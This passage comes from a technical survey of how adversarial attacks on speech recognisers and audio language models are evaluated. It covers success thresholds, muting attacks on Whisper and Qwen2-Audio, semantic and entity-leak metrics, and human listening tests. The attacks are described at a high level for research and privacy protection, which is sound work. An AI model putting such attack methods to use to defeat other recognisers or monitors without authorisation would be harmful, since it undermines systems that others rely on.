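A success rate is the height of the curve at one threshold, and the mean is the area under the whole curve, as long as no utterance improves under attack. In the invented example, Attack A's CER curve stays at 100% up to a threshold of 10%, then at 50% up to 180%. The area is 0.1 × 1 + 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is the mean CER of 95%. Attack B's curve stays at 100% up to 60% and then drops to zero, giving an area of 0.6. The curves cross at 60%, so each attack has the higher success rate over part of the range.

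On LibriSpeech, the strongest attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* raised the WER by at least 10 percentage points on 76.5% of utterances, by at least 33 points on half of them and by at least 100 points on 14.6%. Any of these percentages could be reported as the attack's success rate, and the attack would seem much stronger with the 10-point threshold than with the 100-point one.

A low threshold can also hide a difference between attacks. The researchers trained two versions of their perturbation generator, one on LibriSpeech and one on Common Voice, and tested both on the same 4,697 Common Voice clips. At a threshold of 10 points, they succeeded on 94.0% and 95.0% of the clips. At 100 points, the LibriSpeech version succeeded on 76.3% and the Common Voice version on 48.5%.

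The paper favours the 10-point threshold for comparing utterances of different lengths, because a few invented words cannot inflate a yes-or-no result the way they inflate an average. But the threshold is still easier to pass on short utterances. One additional wrong word is enough in an utterance of ten words or fewer, while a 30-word utterance needs three. In one LibriSpeech test, the attack passed on 91.2% of utterances with 6 to 15 words and on 74.9% of longer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the recogniser using the extra context to recover, but some of it must come from the threshold itself and some from the attack's fixed three-second window.

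### Which utterances enter the count

The simplest alternative to a threshold is to count any wrong transcript as a success, written *f(x′) ≠ y*. This condition is far too lenient for measuring protection, but it suits the formal robustness guarantee that Nafez and colleagues describe, because a single wrong letter would break that guarantee.

Another option is to test only utterances that the recogniser first transcribed correctly. *IO-RAE* used 50 Common Voice clips that Google's service had transcribed correctly before the alteration, and reports a success rate of 100%. With this selection, any error must come from the alteration, but a misspelling still counts the same as a ruined sentence unless the evaluation also sets a threshold.

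Testing only clips that the recogniser gets entirely right also changes which speech the result describes. These clips tend to be short, clear and spoken in a familiar accent. They are probably the hardest to spoil, so the success rate on other speech may be higher. However, a test that leaves out most speakers with an unfamiliar accent does not measure how well the method works for them.

Measuring the rise in error, as *Hearing the Unspoken* does, accounts for the clean error without discarding any clips. Using this measure instead of a fixed threshold makes little difference in AudioShield's main test, because a service with a clean CER of 3% has few clips that start near 50%. The choice matters on Common Voice, where the recogniser in *Hearing the Unspoken* has a clean WER of about 26%. A clip that starts at 45% needs only a small increase to cross a fixed threshold of 50%.

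### Blank transcripts and endless loops

Jin and colleagues found that the commercial services returned some blank transcripts and some that read "NA", which the researchers took as a sign that the service had detected something abnormal. The other recognisers sometimes repeated a short string over and over. The researchers classed all of these outputs as recognition failures and removed them before calculating the scores.

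On Google's service, an average of 23% of AudioShield's clips and 74% of those made with Zong and colleagues' method were removed across the ten training phrases. The number removed for each method on MooER was published, so readers can recalculate the success rates there under other rules.

| Method | Removed, of 2,000 | Success as published | If removed clips count as failures | If removed clips count as successes |
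|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioShield | 366 | 80% | 65% | 84% |
| Zong | 1,472 | 64% | 17% | 90% |
| AdvDDoS | 1,153 | 48% | 20% | 78% |
| Neekhara | 1,220 | 39% | 15% | 76% |

The published 64% success rate for Zong and colleagues' method covers only the 528 clips for which MooER produced an ordinary transcript. Depending on how the removed clips are counted, the rate ranges from 17% to 90%, and the method overtakes AudioShield if they count as successes.

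A blank transcript has a CER of 100% and gives an eavesdropper no words to read, so it should count as a success under the 50% rule. The argument for excluding it is that a recogniser often returns nothing because harsh noise has buried the voice, and the person at the other end of the call may not understand much either. Jin and colleagues therefore treat AudioShield's low number of removals as evidence of good audio. That inference is reasonable, but a listening test measures audio quality directly, and using the success rate to penalise bad audio makes it harder to see what happened to the transcript.

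Blank transcripts may also merit separate treatment when the purpose is to test a recogniser, because a system that returns nothing for damaged audio has arguably failed more safely than one that produces a fluent sentence nobody spoke. A blank might also prompt an eavesdropper to listen to the recording, which a plausible wrong transcript would not.

A single loop can badly distort an average error rate, because its own error rate is so far above 100%. A success rate counts each clip once, however long the output, so there is less reason to exclude loops from it. A loop can still contain words that the speaker said, though, and someone should check for them before counting the loop as protection.

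Jin and colleagues used a different rule for voice assistants, counting an attack as failed if the assistant gave no output. They played ten altered clips per method through a laptop loudspeaker to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, at distances of 10, 20 and 50 centimetres. Alexa gave no output for any of the clips made with Zong and colleagues' method, so the method scored 0 out of 10 at every distance. A speaker who wants to keep the device from recognising anything they say would count all of those attacks as successes.

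Each clip was played three times, and only the best result was kept. AudioShield succeeded on 62 of its 90 combinations of clip, assistant and distance, or 69%. A combination counted as a success if at least one of its three plays succeeded, so the share of individual plays that succeeded could be anywhere from 23% to 69%. A speaker would want to know that share, because they say a sentence only once.

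### Attacks that aim for silence

Some attacks try to produce a blank transcript. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a 0.64-second sound that can be added to the start of any recording. It pushes Whisper to start its output with the special marker that ends a transcript. This is technically a targeted attack, with the empty transcript as its target, but it serves the same purposes as an untargeted one. The paper mentions evading speech moderation and protecting private speech.

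Jin and colleagues would have removed all of this attack's successes under the rule they used for the commercial services, and counted them all as failures under the rule they used for voice assistants.

Raina and colleagues define success as an empty transcript and report the share of utterances that produce one. On LibriSpeech, that share was between 97.8% and 99.7% for eight versions of Whisper. They also report the average number of words in the output, which the attack reduced from about 18 to between 0.04 and 0.56.

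The average length is useful because the utterances that escaped muting tended to be longer. On Whisper's medium multilingual model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack and 25 with it, while those of the muted utterances averaged 17 without it. Measured against Whisper's transcripts of the unaltered speech, the WER for the utterances that escaped was 51%, of which 44 points were deletions. The attack had cut these transcripts short but left most of the remaining words correct. A truncated transcript can therefore pass a WER threshold for success while still containing long stretches of accurate text. Reporting deletions, insertions and substitutions separately would reveal this.

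Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, applied the same idea to language models that accept audio. They kept both measures, counted outputs containing only spaces or line breaks as blank, and also reported the WER. On Qwen2-Audio, 3.2 seconds of added sound muted nearly every utterance, and the WER was 100%, as expected for empty output.

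The share of blank transcripts and the WER moved in opposite directions on another model, Granite-Speech, when it used *beam search*, which keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the best at the end. With 1.6 seconds of added sound, only 17.3% of transcripts were blank, but the WER was 69.4%. With 3.2 seconds, the share of blanks rose to 46.0% while the WER fell to 58.4%. Ma and colleagues note that the model sometimes invented and repeated phrases when the attack did not fully mute it. The shorter sound would have seemed mostly harmless to someone who looked only at the share of blanks.

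### How much ten clips can show

Success rates are estimated from samples, some of them very small. In a live test of AudioShield, a loudspeaker played ten clips to a laptop half a metre away, which altered them and sent them to Google's speech recognition service. The service mistranscribed eight badly enough to count as successes. That is a success rate of 80%, but a system with a true rate of 60% would do at least as well in about one such test in six.

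A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

*[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of clips and *z* is 1.96. For eight out of ten it gives about 49% to 94%.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
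| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| 80.1% of about 2,000 | 78% to 82% |

The fourth row shows the *IO-RAE* result on Google's service, and the last row shows AudioShield's result on iFlytek. With 2,000 clips, AudioShield's 5.5-point lead over Neekhara and colleagues' method on iFlytek is too large to explain by chance.

The live test used only ten clips, too few for fine comparisons between methods. On each of Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, AudioShield succeeded on nine clips and Zong and colleagues' method on eight. On Google, AudioShield succeeded on eight and the other method on four. Jin and colleagues report averages of 87.5% and 70%, but the methods differ by one clip on three of the four services. Pooling the services into 40 results makes the sample look larger than it is, because each service received the same ten clips.

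They also look at the transcripts to explain why some rivals did better with Google Assistant or Alexa at 20 centimetres than at 10, and attribute it to room noise adding to the errors. That may be right, but the differences are one or two clips out of ten, which could easily be chance.

Some differences are meaningful even in small samples. AudioShield's score ranged from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 when the researchers varied the room, the recording device, the speaker and the recogniser. The intervals for those two results do not overlap, so conditions matter, and the average is a poor guide for a speaker whose voice and room resemble the worst case.

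Even a large sample removes only some of the uncertainty. *Hearing the Unspoken* gives intervals for its mean WERs. The interval for its strongest attack is 47.3% to 51.9%, much narrower than the 14-point gap between this mean and the pooled WER for the same transcripts. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. An audio-only version of the generator scored 21.0% when its sound started immediately and 25.8% when it started half a second later. These intervals do not overlap, although a delay should only make the attack harder. The researchers trained a separate generator for each setting, and they note that results were unstable across settings with a delay in every design they tried. Training the same generator several times would show how much of such a difference is due to chance.

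## What can be learned from a wrong transcript?

Suppose a speaker says "the meeting is at nine" and the recogniser writes "the meeting is at five". Two of the 22 characters are wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 9%, and the attack has failed under the 50% rule. Yet the eavesdropper has the wrong time, which is the most important fact, and nothing in the transcript shows the error. If the speaker instead says "recognise speech" and the recogniser writes "wreck a nice beach", the word error rate (WER) is 200% and the CER is 56%. The attack counts as a success, but anyone who says the output aloud can work out the original.

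Unlike edit counts, readers care about some words far more than others, and they use sound and context to undo mistakes.

### Which words survive

Chiquier and colleagues compared how accurately DeepSpeech recognised each word with and without their perturbation, Neural Voice Camouflage. Accuracy fell least for the most common words, such as "the", "our" and "they". It generally fell more for longer words than for shorter ones, and it fell most for "remembered". The researchers argue that it matters little if common words are still recognised, because they by definition carry little information.

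This is correct in the information-theoretic sense, where a word that occurs with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If "the" makes up 5% of running text, each occurrence carries about 4.3 bits, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 carries about 16.6. But this measures only how predictable a word is, not what it reveals to an eavesdropper. Short, common words such as "no", "not", "my", "she" and "two" can matter a lot. The researchers' exceptions, which the perturbation did not affect, include "held" and "often", and a health insurer might care a great deal whether someone drinks "often".

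Common words help a reader guess the missing ones. In "she is in the ___ with a broken ___", the surviving words suggest a hospital and a limb. A single common word reveals little, but a sentence in which most of the common words survive can reveal more.

The effect of word length may come partly from the scoring, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each letter had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a three-letter word would be transcribed correctly 73% of the time and a ten-letter word only 35%. Yet a reader would easily understand "remembared". *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a study of eavesdropping through the metadata of Android phone cameras, makes the same point about its own word accuracy. Some of the long words that Neural Voice Camouflage disrupted may still have been readable.

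### Distance between meanings

One way to score meaning is to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a language model, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SemDist, short for semantic distance, makes one embedding *r* for the whole reference and another, *h*, for the recogniser's output. It then measures the angle between them:

*SemDist = 1 − (r · h) / (|r| |h|)*

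The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and grows with the angle between them. BERTScore keeps a separate embedding for each word or part of a word, matches each with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities.

*Semantic Distance* (2021) gives the example of a speaker saying "she is so cute". The outputs "he is so cute" and "heat is so cute" have the same WER, but their SemDist scores are 0.0031 and 0.0112 respectively. "He" keeps more of the meaning than "heat", though it changes who the sentence is about, which could be what an eavesdropper wanted to know.

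*HATS* (Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores match human judgement. Its 143 French-speaking participants saw a correct text with two faulty transcripts and chose the better transcript. At least seven people judged each of the 1,000 sets, and the table covers the 371 on which everyone agreed. Because people had to choose, a measure that gave both transcripts the same score counted as wrong. The last column excludes these ties.

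| Measure | Agreement with people | Ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 82% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 93% |
| Phoneme error rate | 80% | 14% | 93% |
| BERTScore, best of three language models | 84% | 0% | 84% |
| SemDist, worst of six language models | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| SemDist, best of six language models | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Much of the best SemDist version's lead over CER comes from pairs that CER scores as ties. The last column probably makes the error rates look better than they are, since tied pairs tend to be the hard ones, but it does suggest that when CER scores two transcripts differently, it rarely gives the wrong one the better score. SemDist's performance also depends heavily on its language model, and with the worst of the six it did little better than WER. The researchers deliberately picked difficult pairs, many with equal error rates, so these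 percentages would be different on a random sample.

The lead is smaller in English. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, ran a similar test on audiobook recordings with 119 annotators. WER matched the annotators' unanimous judgments 75% of the time, and CER matched them 86% of the time. The best version of SemDist did slightly better than CER, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They recommend reporting CER by default and adding a semantic measure as a second check.

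Neither test provides much evidence about attacks. The four recognisers in the English test had WERs between 3% and 8%, while a successful attack can push the WER past 80%. The annotators also had the correct text in front of them when they judged which transcript was more faithful, whereas an eavesdropper would have to work out what someone said from a bad transcript alone.

The closest evidence on heavier damage comes from the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to control. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.95 between WER and BERTScore across utterances of varying severity. If attacks behave similarly, switching to BERTScore would rarely change which of two very different attacks looks stronger. The choice of metric would matter more for single utterances.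 For example, one recogniser turned "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" into "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls", which has a WER of 50% although it keeps most of the meaning.

It is also unclear what SemDist score should count as a success. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021) compared scores with users' ratings. Users considered a transcript good enough at a WER of about 12% or a SemDist of about 50 (on a larger scale than the one above), and nonsense at a WER over 50% or a SemDist over 200. The WER threshold for nonsense gives some support to the 50% rule for CER, which is usually stricter because a transcript with half its characters wrong tends to have well over half its words wrong.

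Another way to set the threshold is to use paraphrases. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite each target phrase six ways, changing "You make me sick" to "You disgust me", for example. It used the similarity between each phrase and its rewrites to decide how close a translation had to be to count as having the same meaning. An untargeted attack would instead succeed when the transcript is less similar to the speech than a paraphrase would be. "The meeting is at five" would probably not count as a success, because it resembles the original more closely than many paraphrases do.

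### Content words, names and numbers

A simpler approach is to count how many of the important words appear in the transcript. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, built such a count into an attack called GATAS. It synthesises a sentence with a text-to-speech system, alters individual speech sounds, and searches for versions that the smallest Whisper model gets wrong but that stay close to the unaltered synthetic speech. Because GATAS has to generate the voice itself, it can test recognisers but can't protect a live conversation.

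To measure how much meaning survives, GATAS removes function words such as "the" and "on" from both texts and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "sliding" becomes "slide". It then calculates

*overlap = content words found in both texts / content words in the reference*

The search can stop once the overlap is 0.5 or less and the audio is similar enough to the original. In one case, "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" was transcribed as "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". Two of the four content words ("grand", "season", "hike" and "road") remain, so the overlap is 0.5. The CER is about 16%, so this would have counted as a failure under the 50% rule.

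The overlap also has flaws. It counts "Heiks" as lost, although "Heiks" sounds like "hikes". It ignores word order, so "Ben owes Anna money" would be a perfect match for "Anna owes Ben money". Lists of function words usually include "not", and with such a list "I was at home" would be a perfect match for "I was not at home".

GATAS's reported success rate of 98% counts any change in the transcript as a success and does not use the overlap. To compare attacks, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report an embedding distance between transcripts, which averages 0.44 for GATAS and 0.87 for a standard attack with access to the recogniser's internals. They treat the lower distance as better, a sign that GATAS makes gentler changes, even though its search is designed to change the meaning. For a speaker who wants privacy, the standard attack did better on this measure.

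Names, dates and amounts are often the most sensitive part of a conversation. Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, score them separately. A person first marks the *named entities* in the reference, meaning names of people, places and organisations as well as dates, numbers and sums of money. The named entity error rate is then

*(S + D) / N*

where *N* is the number of words in those entities and *S* and *D* are the substitutions and deletions among them. Insertions don't count, because an extra word says nothing about whether a name leaked. A second version ignores position and simply searches the output for each entity, which works better when a privacy method scrambles the order of the speech.

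One study tested two kinds of obfuscation, shuffling blocks of audio and smoothing the sound over time, on speeches from the European Parliament. These methods are cruder than adversarial perturbations, but they raise the same question of what information leaks. The WER overstated the protection under heavy obfuscation, when it was higher than the entity error rate, and understated the protection in some cases of light obfuscation, when it was lower.

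A transcript with a high WER can still leak information. In one experiment, an eavesdropper with a recogniser trained on smoothed speech had a WER of 60% on lightly smoothed recordings, but still caught 38% of the distinct entities at least once. Further training on parliamentary speeches cut the WER to 41% and raised the share of entities caught to 63%, while the share of other words rose only from 59% to 68%. Most of the gain came from entities that appeared in the new training data, but the recogniser still caught only about 5% of the people's names it had been trained on. Entity recall therefore depends on which names were in the recogniser's training data.

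A misspelled name can still give someone away, so Rajasekhar and colleagues also count near matches. They score the similarity of two words as

*100 × 2M / (length of the first + length of the second)*

where *M* is the number of matching characters, and suggest counting an entity as leaked at a score somewhere between 60 and 80. "Hikes" and "Heiks" share four characters in order, which gives 80, so the word has leaked. "Nine" and "five" score 50, so the time is safe. But "fifteen" and "fifty" score 67, so at a threshold of 60 the measure would report a leak although the eavesdropper has the wrong amount. Numbers really need an exact match. The researchers leave the best threshold to future tests with people, and until someone runs them there is no figure for how well entity recall matches human judgement.

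Some attacks aim only at the important words. *IO-RAE* uses one program to pick out keywords and a language model to suggest plausible replacements, then alters only those parts of the recording. On LibriSpeech, the recogniser produced the intended false text in 96.5% of cases. WER would make this attack look weak, because most of each sentence is still correct. Under keyword recall it counts as fully successful, provided the program chose the right keywords. Somebody has to decide in advance what is sensitive, and a search for names, dates and numbers would miss a sentence such as "I'm going to resign".

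### Scoring the sounds

The phoneme error rate (PER) reflects how much "wreck a nice beach" sounds like "recognise speech" much better than WER does. In a common pronunciation, "recognise speech" has twelve speech sounds. "Wreck a nice beach" drops two of them and changes a third, so the PER is 25%.

Sound seems to matter even to people who only read the transcripts. In *HATS*, the annotators never heard the audio, yet PER matched their judgments slightly more often than CER did. Chhaglani and colleagues use PER as their main measure of leakage because a privacy method can cause many wrong words while leaving the sounds largely recoverable. *Your Camera Can Hear You* reports this pattern for its own eavesdropping method. With a strong signal, 86.6% of the errors were phonetic substitutions and few words were missing, so sentence context revealed considerably more than the word accuracy suggested.

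PER still treats every sound as equally important. Replacing "nine" with "five" in "the meeting is at nine" changes two of the 14 sounds. The resulting PER of 14% suggests a good transcript, even though the meeting time is wrong. When a recogniser outputs fluent text unrelated to what was said, PER, CER and WER are all high, so PER adds little to the other two.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also compare the texts directly. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave several models the pairs from *HATS*. Each model received the correct text, the two faulty transcripts and one worked example, and had to explain its reasoning before choosing a transcript. On pairs where people were unanimous, GPT-4.1 agreed with them 94% of the time and the open model Qwen3.5-35B 92%, both slightly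 better than the best SemDist. Small models did poorly, with Qwen3-0.6B at 50%, which is chance level. On all 1,000 pairs, including those on which people disagreed, GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 79%.

For an attack, it is more useful to score one transcript at a time. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues also had a model sort transcripts into four classes: identical, useful, bad (the meaning is partly altered) and incomprehensible. They checked these labels against SemDist rather than human judgments, so it's hard to say how far to trust them. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a collection of speech in African languages, compared its judge's scores with those of native speakers. The judge gave 1 if the meaning was intact, 0.5 if it was partly intact and 0 if it was lost. On 99 transcripts in Akan and Amharic, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71, and the average difference was 0.14. That is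 close enough to compare averages over many utterances, but not to determine whether the meaning of a particular sentence leaked.

A judge's answers can vary with the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) has its judge decide yes or no whether the meaning is preserved, and reduces the variation by swapping the order and combining several rounds. An evaluation of an attack would also need to name the exact model and prompt so that others could repeat it.

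A bigger problem for privacy is that the judge in the usual set-up sees the correct text. Someone who knows that the speaker said "sugar" can easily find it in "Shubber", which GATAS produced, but an eavesdropper would have to work it out from "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". A fairer test would give the model only the wrong transcript, ask it to reconstruct what the speaker said, and score the answer against the reference. None of the papers on the attacks discussed here reports such a test. *Hearing the Unspoken*, for example, scores its attack only by WER and quantities derived from it.

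### Repairing the transcript

Researchers have tried such reconstruction on other kinds of damaged text. *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech* (2026) used a language model to correct transcripts of speech by people with speech disorders. The corrections lowered the WER by 3.1 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but the model did not always recover the right text. If an attack had raised the WER to 80%, a reduction of that size would leave it above 70%.

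Repair works best on scattered spelling mistakes. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (2025), which reconstructs typing from the sound of the keys, gives the example of "attwnded" corrected to "attended". Severe damage is harder to repair. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025), the recogniser's guesses limit what a language model can correct. If the noise is louder than the speech, those guesses contain too many errors to help, so the paper uses video of the speaker's lips instead.

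Language models also add their own mistakes when correcting transcripts. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) lists several, including continuing the text, returning nothing, tidying up the speaker's grammar and changing the facts. *From Silent Signals to Natural Language* (2025), which turns silently mouthed speech into text, guards against such mistakes by discarding any correction whose confidence is below 0.7. An eavesdropper who skips such checks may get a convincing sentence that the speaker never said.

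An eavesdropper can get some idea of which words to trust by comparing several recognisers. Chhaglani and colleagues tested this on 30 clips in which a privacy filter had suppressed the speech, flagging every word that at least two recognisers found in the same clip. At the filter's strongest setting, the recognisers agreed on 17 words, 8 of which were among the 74 actually spoken. At the weakest setting, they agreed on 42 words, and 32 were correct. Agreement was therefore a fairly good guide under weak protection but a poor one under strong protection.

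None of these repair experiments used transcripts from an untargeted attack, so they can't establish whether a transcript above 50% CER is useless, as Neekhara and colleagues assumed when they chose that threshold. They do suggest that a language model is unlikely to routinely restore whole sentences at that level, at least when the recogniser has replaced the words instead of misspelling them. A model fills gaps with probable words, which helps with "attended" but gives it no way to choose between "nine" and "five".

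An eavesdropper may not need the whole sentence. Suppose someone says "so I was going to say that Margaret has cancer" and the recogniser writes only "Margaret has cancer". It has deleted 27 of 46 characters, so the CER is 59% and the attack counts as a success. Yet the transcript contains everything the speaker would have wanted to hide. The muting attack by Raina and colleagues left shortened transcripts of this kind when it failed to silence Whisper completely. To support the claim that transcripts above the threshold are useless, an evaluation would have to repair them with a language model and count the names, numbers and other sensitive words that an eavesdropper could still read.

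## Can people still understand the altered speech?

An attack meant to protect a conversation has to be tested on people as well as on recognisers. Loud static, for example, would garble an eavesdropper's transcript, but it would also prevent the callers from understanding each other.

Researchers have asked listeners whether they can hear the change, how good the speech sounds, and what words the speaker said. The results of these tests often don't match, but researchers sometimes use the result of one as evidence for another.

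### Noticing a change and missing a word

*Audibility* is whether a listener can hear the change, *quality* is how good the speech sounds, and *intelligibility* is whether the listener can make out the words. A crackle on a telephone line is audible and unpleasant, but people can still understand each other. A synthetic voice can sound clean but pronounce a name so badly that listeners can't recognize it.

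To test whether an alteration is audible, experimenters usually play listeners the original and the altered recording and ask either whether the two are the same or which is the original. A same-or-different test also has to include some identical pairs, because listeners sometimes report differences that aren't there. In a test that asks which recording is the original, listeners who hear no difference will still be right half the time.

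To measure quality, listeners usually rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the ratings are averaged into a *mean opinion score*. MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) is better for detecting small differences. Listeners compare several versions of one recording side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include a deliberately poor one (the anchor) and an unlabelled copy of the original (the hidden reference), so the experimenter can discard the answers of anyone who rates the original badly.

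To test intelligibility, experimenters ask listeners to write down what they hear, then compute the listeners' word error rate (WER) against the reference transcript, as they would for a recogniser.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, used several of these tests in one study. Their attack was targeted, so the study provides little evidence about untargeted attacks, but it shows how much results can differ between tests. The researchers made four versions of the attack and recruited 25 colleagues and friends to listen online.

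| Version | Heard as clean | Judged identical to the original | Average quality rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 82% | 90% | not ranked |
| Basic attack | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Attack built to survive playback in a room | 2% | not tested | 3.68 |
| Attack hidden under louder sounds | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Attack with both features | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

Listeners heard something unusual in 18% of the unaltered recordings, so some of their "altered" answers for attacked recordings must also be false alarms. The wording of the question also mattered. For the attack hidden under louder sounds, listeners judged the original and altered recordings identical 44% of the time, but when asked to pick out the original, they were right 80% of the time. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each waveform, which may have helped them.

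In the transcription task, every listener wrote down the sentence correctly, whichever version they heard. This included the attack built to survive playback, even though almost everyone heard that version as altered and it ranked last for quality. Measuring only audibility and quality would have made it look like a failure.

Every transcription was correct, but this is limited evidence. The task used one sentence, and each person heard one of its five versions, so each version had about five listeners. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for success rates.

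### The test that a privacy claim needs

An audibility test suits a hidden voice command, which the device's owner must not notice. When two people alter their own call to protect it from speech recognition, they still need to understand each other. Only asking listeners to transcribe the speech or answer questions about what was said can show whether they do.

Whether the alteration is audible matters to people protecting their calls if an eavesdropper who notices something odd might listen in person. The eavesdropper hears only the altered version, so asking whether a single recording sounds unusual is a fairer test than playing it beside the original. Sound quality matters because people will stop using a system that makes every call unpleasant. Good results for audibility or quality don't show that the listener understood what was said.

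Jin and colleagues surveyed listeners about the quality of speech altered by AudioShield, which changes a compressed code of the speech and synthesises a new recording from it. They recruited 53 people aged 18 to 30 in the United States and Australia through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and discarded four who gave every clip the same score. The remaining 49 each rated 25 shuffled clips, five unaltered and five from each of four protection methods, without knowing which were altered.

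| Method | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|
| AudioShield | 2.91 |
| Neekhara and colleagues' method | 1.56 |
| AdvDDoS | 1.44 |
| Zong and colleagues' method | 1.16 |

Listeners clearly preferred AudioShield's audio. The gap is far too large to be chance for these clips, though there were only five per method. The results don't include a score for the unaltered clips, so it isn't clear how much AudioShield itself reduces quality.

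Listeners were instructed to consider "both the magnitude of the noise and the naturalness of the audio". A score of 3 meant slight noise and average naturalness, and a 1 meant very loud noise and very poor naturalness. The scale does not refer to the words. This is a particular problem for AudioShield, whose decoder can produce a fairly clean voice that mispronounces a word. A listener could reasonably give such a clip a 3.

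Jin and colleagues require that the person receiving the call can still understand it. Their survey also asked people to transcribe each clip, which would have tested this directly, but the published results are only opinion scores. Those scores make it more plausible that people can understand speech altered by AudioShield than speech altered by the noisier methods.

The researchers also collected opinion scores in two more realistic settings. In their live test of ten clips, AudioShield scored 3.12 and the other methods scored between 1.28 and 1.95. In a trial over the video-calling service Zoom, 36 people gave AudioShield an average of 3.61. The researchers point out that this is higher than 3.12, but the two ratings could differ because of the clips or the listeners, so the increase does not show that Zoom improved the sound. The scores suggest that AudioShield's audio remains tolerable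 in a call, but they do not measure how many words listeners understood.

### People and machines on the same scale

Because WER can be calculated for any transcript, an evaluator can give the same clips to people and to a recogniser and compare their errors. A full comparison needs four numbers: the WER of people and of the recogniser, each on unaltered and altered speech. The rise in human WER measures how much the attack hinders conversation. Without the human WER on unaltered speech, an evaluator cannot tell whether listeners struggled because of the attack or because the speaker mumbled.

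An early comparison of this kind, *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018), lacks that score. Its program altered 100 short clips from Common Voice by trial and error. For each clip, it made 100 slightly noisy copies and kept those that changed the transcript most while staying close to the original sound. It then blended and varied those copies for up to 50 rounds. The target recognisers, DeepSpeech and Kaldi, are now long out of date.

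In the listening test, 27 people transcribed altered clips, producing 225 data points. The paper calls the results word error rates, but they appear to be average numbers of wrong words per clip, since it also describes some of the same figures as distances in words.

| Transcriber | Audio | Wrong words per clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | unaltered | 0.5 |
| Kaldi | unaltered | 1.0 |
| People | altered | 1.5 |
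| DeepSpeech | altered, untargeted | 3.7 to 5.4 |
| Kaldi | altered, untargeted | 3.9 to 4.7 |

The ranges come from two versions of the search. People made far fewer errors than the machines, so the attack did more than ruin the audio. But Khare and colleagues conclude that people found no significant difference between the altered and original clips, and the 1.5 errors per clip don't support that. The clips seem to average about five words, so listeners got roughly 30% of the words wrong. If they would have missed 1.4 words per clip in the originals, the attack added almost no errors, but if they would have missed 0.3, it added more than one per clip.

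The human average also includes clips from both targeted and untargeted attacks, while the machine figures in the table cover only untargeted attacks. The other answers suggest that the changes were mild. More than 80% of participants needed little or no effort to understand the clips, and participants could tell altered clips from originals only half the time, no better than guessing. When asked whether the audio seemed artificial or altered, 27% said they could hear ticks in the background.

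Chiquier and colleagues tested Neural Voice Camouflage, the air-conditioner-like sound from 2021, by having people transcribe both altered and unaltered speech, which is the right comparison. Listeners made "only 4% more errors" with the perturbation present. The paper gives almost no other detail, omitting the number of listeners, the number of clips and the two error rates behind the 4%.

It is also unclear whether the 4% increase in listeners' errors is absolute or relative. If listeners get 5% of words wrong in the unaltered speech, an increase of four percentage points would raise that to 9%, while a relative increase of 4% would raise it to 5.2%, too small a change to notice. Either increase is much smaller than the rise in DeepSpeech's WER, so if the test was sound, the attack affected DeepSpeech much more than it affected listeners.

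A test needs about 635 words each of altered and unaltered speech to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 9% at the usual significance level. That is more than 60 ten-word sentences of each. This assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster in difficult sentences and among inattentive listeners, so a real test needs more speech.

Separate averages for people and machines can also hide how often an attack fools the recogniser and leaves the speech understandable on the same utterance. Suppose a recogniser fails on 80% of utterances and people understand 80%. If the recogniser fails on every utterance that people can't understand, only 60% of utterances meet both goals. If it gets all of those utterances right, 80% do. The first case seems more likely, because a change strong enough to confuse people will usually confuse a recogniser too.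 An evaluator who has both sets of transcripts can report the share of utterances that meet both goals.

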